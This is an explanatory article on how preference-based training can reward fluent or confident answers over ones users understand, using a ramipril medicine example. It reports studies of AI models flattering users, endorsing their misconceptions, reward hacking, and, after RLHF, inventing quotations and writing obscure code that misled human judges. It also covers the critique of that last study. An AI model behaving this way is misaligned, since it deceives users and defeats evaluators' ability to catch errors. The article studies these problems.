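# Training language models to be understood by their users, not only rated well

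## What it means for a user to understand an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, train these programs further to answer questions, and much of that training uses people's judgements of which of two answers is better. These judgements don't show whether a person could restate the answer an hour later, use it, or notice a mistake in it. Some researchers now want training to reward those abilities directly, so they need to define them.

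Take a constructed example. A patient has been on ramipril for a year. Ramipril is a common medicine for high blood pressure and heart failure, and it works, according to the NHS's *About ramipril*, by widening the blood vessels. The patient feels fine and asks an AI assistant whether the daily tablet is still necessary. One possible answer is fluent and confident:

> Yes. Ramipril relaxes your blood vessels so your heart doesn't have to work so hard. Feeling fine means the treatment is working. Taking your tablet every day will keep protecting your heart, brain and kidneys for years to come.

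Another is plainer:

> Yes, you should keep taking ramipril even though you feel well. If you get vomiting, severe diarrhoea or a high temperature, you should ring your doctor, because you may have to pause the tablets until you can eat and drink again. Ramipril can harm your kidneys when your body is short of fluid.

Both answers deal correctly with the question the patient asked, but the words "without exception" are a problem. The NHS's *How and when to take ramipril* tells patients to keep taking it when they feel well, but to contact their doctor if they get a high temperature, vomiting or severe diarrhoea, since the doctor may tell them to stop for a while. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Medicine sick day guidance* explains that medicines of this family can stop the kidneys working properly in a dehydrated patient. So the first answer's claim about kidneys is ordinarily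 true, but not when the patient has stomach flu.

### Six outcomes of reading an answer

A patient who reads a language model's answer may prefer it, believe it, find it clear, pass a test on it, detect an error in it, or act well on it. In everyday speech, people call most of these "understanding", but any of the six can occur without some of the others.

| Outcome | How an observer would find out | A case where it parts from another outcome |
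|---|---|---|
| Prefers the answer | Ask which of two answers is better (a preference rating) | A patient picks the first answer for its warmth, then rings a pharmacist anyway, unwilling to believe a chatbot about medicines |
| Believes it | Ask how likely its claims are to be true | A patient believes the second answer because it sounds like a doctor, and next day cannot name one of the illnesses in it |
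| Feels it was clear | Ask for the patient's own report (perceived understanding) | The first answer has no exception to hold in mind, so it feels clearer and leaves the patient knowing less |
| Passes a test on it | Put questions with the text out of sight | A nurse can repeat the first answer accurately and does not believe it |
| Detects an error in it | See whether the patient objects to a false statement | A patient who once had a leaflet about sick days objects to "without exception", but has no idea what kidneys have to do with it |
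| Acts well on it | Watch what the patient does when the occasion comes | A patient who has understood the second answer completely still swallows the tablet, out of habit, on a morning of vomiting |

The patient ultimately needs to act well, but we can learn little about an answer from a single good action that follows it. A patient who believed the first answer will do everything right if they never catch a stomach bug.

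The feeling of clarity deserves particular suspicion because it is the outcome readers most easily mistake for understanding. Psychologists call one form of this mistake the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they know how a zip or a bicycle works until somebody asks them to explain it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies the idea to people who bring personal problems to a language model. The model can turn a muddled problem into a tidy story, and the user may mistake the tidiness for insight and see no further need to check. The first ramipril answer invites a similar mistake. A patient who follows the small mechanism it describes (relaxed vessels, less work for the heart) may well feel that they understand the whole subject.

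### Levels of comprehension

Researchers measure comprehension by testing what a reader can correctly recall, infer or apply after reading. The psychologist Walter Kintsch gave the standard account of how the demands of these three tasks differ.

In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson describe how a reader decodes the words and grammar of a text and combines word meanings into propositions, small units of meaning such as "the valves open in one direction". The reader links propositions that concern the same thing or are related as cause and effect, and sorts them under the text's larger topics. The resulting network, called the textbase, holds the meaning that the text itself expresses. The situation model goes beyond the textbase and is the reader's picture of what the text describes. Van Dijk and Kintsch, in a 1983 passage quoted by Gernsbacher, described it as a mental representation of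 the "events, actions, persons, and in general the situation". Building this model requires prior knowledge, and the reader's goals shape the result.

Kintsch and Rawson illustrate the idea with a turtle that sits on a log while a fish swims under the log. Most readers know at once that the turtle was above the fish, although the text doesn't say so, because they can picture the scene. Kintsch and Rawson also give a longer example, a textbook passage on the valves of the heart. A reader who formed only a textbase might be able to recite the passage and say that it was about valves, but could not work out anything further about how the heart functions.

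Three questions about the second ramipril answer separate the levels:

- *Recall.* Which illnesses should make you ring your doctor?
- *Inference.* Why does a stomach bug matter here when a sprained ankle does not?
- *Application.* You have had an operation on your mouth and have drunk almost nothing for two days. You have no fever and have not vomited. Do you take the tablet as usual?

A textbase is enough for the recall question. Inference can involve both representations. *Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students* distinguishes inferences that connect ideas within a text, which help to form the textbase, from the integration of background knowledge, which produces a situation model. The ankle question needs some background knowledge, since the patient has to know that a sprain doesn't make the body lose water. The application question is harder because the answer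 never mentions operations. A patient who had memorised its list of illnesses would find no match and take the tablet, but one who had pictured a body short of fluid and kidneys under strain would see that two days without drinking should be treated like vomiting, and would ring the doctor. The Gloucestershire guidance supports this, listing any cause of reduced fluid intake alongside diarrhoea and fever.

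Wolfe and Bowdle (2024) point out in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, an essay for college teachers, that the situation model depends on the reader as well as the text and can differ from what the text says. Whether an answer is comprehensible therefore depends on who is reading it. A nurse and a newly diagnosed patient will form different situation models from the same sixty words, and a sentence about kidneys that one of them doesn't need may be what the other needs most.

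A situation model can also be vivid, coherent and false. The first answer gives a clear picture in which every tablet adds a little protection. A patient may infer from it that the tablet is especially important during an illness, which follows from the text but is wrong about the medicine. Whether this inference counts as comprehension depends on whether the tester marks it against the text or against the facts. The facts are the more sensible standard for someone who reads in order to act, at least for application questions, and the tester must then take the marking key from a source other than the answer being tested. The format of the questions also matters. Wolfe and Bowdle regard multiple-choice items as often better suited to testing the textbase and open questions to testing the situation model, with exceptions.

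### Readability, persuasiveness, trust and checkability

Several neighbouring ideas are easier to measure than comprehension and sometimes stand in for it.

Readability usually means a score that a formula computes from surface features such as sentence length and syllable count. The instruction "Take it each day, even when you are sick" uses short, common words and scores as easy to read, even though it is bad advice. *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (Woo, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that imitates students reading textbook passages. It uses a readability formula as one lightweight signal of difficulty and separately tracks each imitated student's vocabulary, background knowledge, misconceptions and actual learning.

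Persuasiveness is how far a text moves a reader's belief, whether or not towards the truth. A patient about to stop taking ramipril might read the first answer and decide to continue, having taken in only its tone. That outcome is good, but the same tone would have been just as persuasive if the advice had been wrong.

Trust is a willingness to rely on an answer without checking it. A patient who follows an assistant's advice on ramipril because it was right about a train time last week has shown trust but not understanding. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) sets two requirements for explanations that accompany a model's answers. Users should find them helpful, and they should help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. An explanation that raises trust in both correct and incorrect answers can meet the first requirement while failing the second.

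Checkability is how reliably a weaker reader, one who knows less about the matter than the author, can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. A patient can check the second answer's list of illnesses against official guidance in a minute without knowing why dehydration is dangerous. A reader may also understand every step of a clear explanation and have no way to know whether one of the steps is true.

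Much of the research on these questions uses the word "legibility", but its meaning varies from author to author. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) collects several definitions. Under one, a text is legible if a weak verifier can use it to reject bad answers (checkability). Under another, it is legible if a human can read and follow it. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether a weaker language model can finish a task when given part of a stronger model's written reasoning. A text might do well by one of these definitions and badly by another, so a claim that a method "improves legibility" means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

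### How training shapes what a model writes

Developers begin with pretraining. They run a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet, through a network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) more accurately. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on what follows pretraining, describes a base model given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with calendar entries and other stray web text. To make the model more like an assistant, developers next train it to imitate good answers to sample questions.

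Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward has to reflect everything the developers want from an answer, because the algorithm has no other information about which answers are good.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number comes from preference ratings, in which people compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a single score. This model can score millions of new answers without human raters. If most raters preferred the warm ramipril answer, the reward model would tend to give high scores to warmth, and perhaps to phrases like "without exception", in answers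 about other medicines.

The standard set-up also scores an answer before its later effects are known. Lambert notes that an episode is usually one prompt and one answer, with a single reward for the whole answer. The patient gets the stomach bug weeks after the episode ends, so nothing that happens then can change the score.

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a long enough search will turn up answers that score well for bad reasons. This is reward hacking: the measured reward rises and the quality it was meant to measure does not. Developers commonly restrain it with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions. Training then seeks the model $\pi$ that maximises

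$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers sampled from the new model $\pi$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the new model often produces answers that the old one would rarely produce.

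The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the starting model. Suppose the reward model scores the confident ramipril answer 0.2 higher than the plain one. At the optimum of this objective, the odds of the confident answer against the plain one rise by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$. That is about 1.2 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.1, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting habits whether or not those habits serve the reader.

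Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In the simplest case, the program returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If the task is to sum all primes below 20, the program checks whether the final answer is 77. If the task is to write code, it runs the code on inputs whose correct outputs are known. This reward is much harder to hack, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have dropped the KL penalty from their RLVR runs to let the models explore more freely. In the primes example, the program does not check the working, so a response that reaches 77 earns a 1 whether its explanation would teach a pupil something or is one that no pupil could follow.

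Developers often combine the two kinds of reward. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, an early and influential reasoning model, used automatic checks for reasoning problems and, for general requests, reward models built from preferences.

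## What models learn when people's ratings are the reward

A rater sees the two answers to the patient's question about ramipril side by side and clicks on one. In the standard set-up, training uses only that click. The rater may have picked the confident answer because it was warm, because it was shorter or because it seemed better informed, but the reason isn't recorded.

### From a click to a reward

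Developers collect thousands of these choices and fit a reward model to them. They usually start from a copy of the language model and swap its last layer, which predicts the next token, for one that outputs a single number, $r$. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 ties these numbers to choices. It gives each answer a strength of $e^{r}$ and makes the chance that answer A wins equal to A's share of the combined strength:

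$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second. If the confident ramipril answer scores 1 point above the plain one, $\exp(-1)$ is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the confident answer is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The predicted chance is 0.5 when the gap is 0 and about 0.95 when it is 3.

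Fitting the reward model uses the same formula to find scores from the raters' recorded choices. For each choice, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked. If the confident answer scores 1 point higher than the plain one, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picked the confident answer and 1.31 when the rater picked the plain one. If 73 raters in 100 pick the confident answer, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is very close to 1. Adding 10 points to both scores changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gap. A high reward therefore means that raters would probably pick an answer over the alternatives, which can happen even when all of them leave the reader confused.

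Developers then train a language model, called the policy, on this reward. Under Bradley–Terry, $e^{\text{gap}}$ is the odds that raters chose the higher-scoring answer over the other. KL-penalised training multiplies the policy's odds of giving that answer over the other by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, which is the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a $\beta$ of 0.04 in most runs. At that value, if 52.4% of raters prefer one answer, which is odds of about 1.10, training multiplies the policy's odds of giving it by about 11.

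Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before preference training and one from after it, continue thousands of medical abstracts. The later version used the adjective "nuanced" about 84 times as often and the verb "underscore" about 29 times as often. They then showed people pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many such words and one with few, and participants chose the word-heavy abstract 52.4% of the time. This is suggestive at best, because the standard error implied by their mixed-effects regression is about 1.6 points, which puts the result only one and a half standard errors above an even split. When the word-heavy abstract contained "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, participants chose it only 46.6% of the time.

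Nobody in this process tests what the rater understood. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 according to "how happy would you personally be to receive each of the responses?" They left ease of understanding out of a separate checklist of errors because they considered it too subjective. That is sensible if annotators have to agree with one another, but neither the rating question nor the checklist covered comprehension.

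Comprehension can still affect the reward if raters notice something that accompanies it. In an invented set of 100 pairs, the plainer answer always teaches the reader more. Raters notice this in 20 pairs and choose the plainer answer. In the other 80, they notice only the tone and choose the warmer answer 56 times, so warmer answers win 56 of the 100 comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish the two groups of pairs will score warm answers about 0.24 above plain ones, and training will push the policy away from the answers that taught more, including in the 20 pairs where raters had noticed the difference.

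### Where reward models part from raters

A reward model also makes mistakes that its raters would not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured these mistakes for five habits of machine-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

Such habits are hard to study in ordinary text because they often occur alongside other differences. A longer answer, for example, often contains more facts. So Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one habit, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Because the model had rewritten both texts, the general effects of rewriting should cancel out. They used 100 questions per habit. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward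 models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, and three commercial language models evaluated the same pairs.

| Habit | What the rewrite did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Made the same point in more words | Models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs |
| Structure | Turned prose into a list | Models favoured the list in 89.5% of pairs, and people mostly did too |
| Jargon | Swapped plain words for technical ones | Reward models went against the human majority in over half of pairs |
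| Vagueness | Replaced a few specific claims with many broad ones | Reward models went against the human majority in over half of pairs |
| Sycophancy | Praised or agreed with the person asking | Language-model judges favoured it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, people in about 50% |

Averaged over all five habits, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On jargon and vagueness, they conflicted more than half the time, which is worse than choosing at random. The 89.5% for lists is probably the least alarming number in the table, because people liked the lists nearly as much and the reward models conflicted with them in only about 15% of those pairs. The study's votes don't measure whether a list helps a reader remember or use the content.

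For sycophancy, by contrast, the reward models favoured the flattering version about as often as people did. But they disagreed with people about which answer was better in roughly 40% of the individual pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the strength of each habit with the choices. The average correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. Because the signs differ, the reward model was not just exaggerating a human taste. The training data suggest how this happens. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, human raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer used a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. In ordinary answers, jargon may often appear alongside expertise, and a reward model can't distinguish which of the two the rater was rewarding. Once the rewrites had separated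 them, people tended to reject the jargon, but the reward models still scored it highly. Raters go wrong mainly by failing to notice things, while reward models go wrong by giving credit to whatever usually accompanied the things that raters did notice.

Better data partly reduces errors of the second kind. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the losing answer had been rewritten to show one of the habits. The average conflict rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by four or five points for lists and sycophancy. Some of the remaining conflict is surely noise in the human votes, since three voters is a small number. The pairs were also artificial, in English, and limited to single questions with no follow-up.

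### Length, and what people say they value

Asking raters what they care about would not have exposed these habits. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated how important various qualities of AI answers were to them, then scored answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. The analysis covered 29,347 scored answers. Helpfulness and factuality were the top stated priorities, each averaging close to 90 out of 100. But among answers to the same prompt, the feature most strongly associated with the score was length, which the survey had not mentioned. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the other measured features and for which model wrote it.

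People may know what they want from an answer, but they reward factuality as they perceive it. When Chen and colleagues represented each quality by a feature they could compute from the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality, people who said they cared about a quality gave its feature no detectable extra weight. Their stated priorities did match their scores when the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of how factual or creative each model was. Longer answers came across as more factual and informative, whereas the density of numbers and names had almost no relation to that impression.

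The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, so participants may have scored longer answers higher because those answers were often better. More participants asked for longer answers at some point (24%) than for shorter ones (7%), and those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores.

RLHF can turn raters' preference for longer answers into most of what a policy learns. Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on WebGPT, a set of questions with human choices between long answers. The average output grew from 100 tokens to 230. To separate other improvements from the effect of length, they grouped outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the total gain in reward remained when outputs of similar length were compared. The figure was 27% for a set of assistant dialogues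 and 53% for technical questions, where the starting answers were already near the length limit.

They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded the policy for approaching a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. These judges may be biased towards length, but that can't be the whole explanation. The answers trained with the length rule averaged only 118 tokens, while the longest of eight samples from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and showed no improvement (preferred 48% of the time). Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length.

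People in these datasets chose longer answers only slightly more often than shorter ones, but the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Apart from length, the model had learned very little about what people wanted. When Singhal and colleagues trained it on pairs balanced for length, its accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, not far above guessing.

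### Confident wording

Raters are also poor at spotting factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. Hosking and colleagues told several models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers who couldn't see that instruction to mark factual errors. The three researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | The researchers found them in |
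|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. The instructions told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but either most did not bother or they saw no need to check a confident sentence. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased, and the cautious answers were shorter, which left less room for error. Even so, biased marking alone can't easily explain a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

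The overall quality scores came from a different group of crowdworkers and had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness. It isn't clear which causes which, since good answers may sound surer. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, came across as more assertive than other models with the same quality score. They call this finding preliminary, because the models differed in many other ways, and it doesn't show whether RLHF itself makes errors harder for people to catch.

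Reward models show a cruder form of the same bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and added a line to each answer stating a confidence from 0 to 10. When two copies of an answer differed only in that number, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the high number, whether the answer was the better or the worse one of its pair. When the better answer stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence, the reward models chose the worse answer far more often than they did without the confidence lines.

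Preference datasets rarely contain such confidence lines, so raters are very unlikely to have taught this directly. Most likely, the reward models learned to favor confident prose and generalized that preference to numerical confidence scores. Policies trained with RLHF show a matching tendency to report high confidence. When asked how sure they were of their answers to a set of common-sense questions, they gave scores clustered near the top of the scale, while the same models' scores before RLHF were more spread out.

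Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One trains the reward model on extra comparisons in which a good answer should earn more with a high number and a bad answer more with a low one. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the arithmetic. It strips the confidence line, scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and pays

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores and $s$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average earns a bonus of 0.8 for claiming 90% confidence, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8 for the same claim. Neither method uses the true answers, so what the policy learns to predict is whether the reward model will like its answer. That turned out to be a useful stand-in. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first method cut the average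 gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 points relative to ordinary RLHF, for a Llama model, and accuracy rose slightly.

### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in raters' choices. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic in terms of 23 features, such as "truthful", "concise" and "matches user's beliefs". They then fitted a model to predict from these features which answer the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. All 23 features describe the answer rather than what a reader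 took away from it. Together they predicted 71.3% of choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether answers that agree with a user's mistake are rated above answers that correct it. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake above a bare correction in 95% of cases. That figure overstates the evidence for bias, because a rater might fairly mark down a correction that explains nothing. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without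 internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Optimising against a reward model trained on people's ratings makes some forms of sycophancy worse, but not all. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated users' mistakes more often. When the researchers instead sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest score, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured declined. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must also have contributed to it.

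In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

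This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of other changes in the same update, such as changes to the model's memory of past conversations. The events before the release are better established. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' concerns. User approval therefore failed both as part of the reward and as the check on what the reward had produced.

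In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This might well have caught the flattery, but it would do less for the ramipril patient, who could be satisfied for years with an answer that left out what to do when ill.

### What better raters could fix

Raters reward some of what makes an answer easy to understand. In PRISM, answers that stuck to the prompt scored higher, as did answers free of defects such as repetition and broken-off sentences. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon and vagueness, people penalized both more than the reward models did. So a fair part of the problem arises when ratings are turned into a reward, and developers can reduce that part without asking raters to do anything new.

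Developers can also ask more of raters. Hosking and colleagues found that people who went through a checklist of errors before giving an overall score gave those errors more weight. They recommend trained, well-motivated annotators. They also found some evidence that tone and quality can vary independently, since one commercial model, Command 52B, earned good scores while sounding less assertive than its rivals. But a checklist helps only with errors that raters notice, and an assertive tone makes errors harder to notice. Catching factual errors therefore requires raters who know the subject or have the time and tools to check the claims.

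Expertise is less help in judging whether a user will understand an answer, and may even get in the way. A nurse comparing the two ramipril answers would see that the first omits the advice about illness, and would probably choose the second. But the nurse already knows why dehydration matters, and so can only guess whether the sentence about kidneys would lead a newly diagnosed patient to the right decision after two days without fluids. Asking the patient which answer is better wouldn't reveal this either.

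## Whether rating-based training makes wrong answers more convincing

Raters miss more factual errors in answers that sound confident, and models trained with RLHF tend to sound confident. Researchers can test whether the training itself makes errors harder to catch by showing people the same model's answers from before and after the training and counting how many of the wrong answers they accept as correct.

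Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asking people to judge whether each answer was correct. In related experiments, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked readers how confident they were that a model's answer was right (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*), and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far a conversation with a model changed people's political beliefs (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). None of these experiments measured whether people understood what the model told them.

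### People's verdicts before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

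As is usual in RLHF, the training reward was a more easily obtained substitute for the true answers. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used a rule that imitated how their judges tested programs. In a pilot study the judges had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule gave a reward of 1 to a program that passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 to any other. These rewards had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between judges.

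Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The readers could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, and a 5,000-token passage takes most people well over ten minutes to read. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

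| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on verdicts about arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

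Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The last column shows the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges took to be correct, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Wen and colleagues report increases of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, the differences between the two figures in the first and last rows. The relative increases are both about 60%. After training with the first reward model, judges accepted 58.5% of these wrong answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

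The judges put in at least as much effort after the training. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training, so the result was not produced by a few gullible judges. With only ten programmers, though, the programming result barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

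The judges' written reasons suggest why they accepted wrong answers. In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and an argument could start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the evidence seemed to fit. One answer about open-access publishing contained a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and a judge agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

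In programming, the trained model wrote less readable code, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Wen and colleagues describe two wrong programs for the same problem. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clear structure let the judge find the error easily. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, but it passed every test the judge wrote, and the judge relied on those tests because the code was hard to follow. This is the experiment's closest evidence about comprehension. The judges understood less of the code they approved, and nothing in the reward discouraged that.

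### Faults in the reading experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline that had unintentionally misled people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) wanted to build on the code and came to doubt that description. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, they report that the reading experiment withheld essential information from both the policy and the reward models.

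The policy had to answer questions about passages that the code cut off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened ones in the training set did not contain enough to answer the question. During this training, the reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so they couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. They could still give a high score to an argument that sounded right, and a policy that can't work out the right answer has few other ways to raise its reward.

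When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model settled on one letter, A in some runs and B in others, and gave it for about 98% of questions. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. A model that always gives the same letter is right about half the time on a balanced two-option test. The finding that RLHF failed to improve correctness is therefore very weak evidence about RLHF, because the model in this experiment had hardly any way to become more accurate.

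Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2, which can't take in more than 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it chose an answer, instead of choosing first and then justifying it. Reward and accuracy now both rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

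The new prompts also describe a checker that marks each quotation as genuine or unverified, which would make a reward model less likely to be misled by invented evidence. To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passages accounts for most of the gain. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose. This no longer happened, so either the newer model or the new prompts must have prevented it, but they did not test which.

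They read this as a sign that the original result was fragile, which is reasonable. But they count a run as reward hacking only if the reward goes up and accuracy goes down. That definition excludes runs in which accuracy stays flat while the arguments become more convincing, and Wen and colleagues had reported flat accuracy with rising approval.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so no people judged the answers from any of these reruns. They also did not repeat the experiment with the reward model trained on verdicts about arguments. Each of their runs with full passages needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They made only a few checks on programming and found a milder form of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged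 dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

### Wen and colleagues' reply

In a response included in the critique, Wen and colleagues wrote that they had not prompted or fine-tuned the models to deceive, and that no reward function rewarded deceiving people. They said the reward models' flaws were part of the design, but the flaws' effect on human judges was unintended. They defended the setup as realistic, arguing that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on long texts. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check a long article. They stood by their conclusion but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

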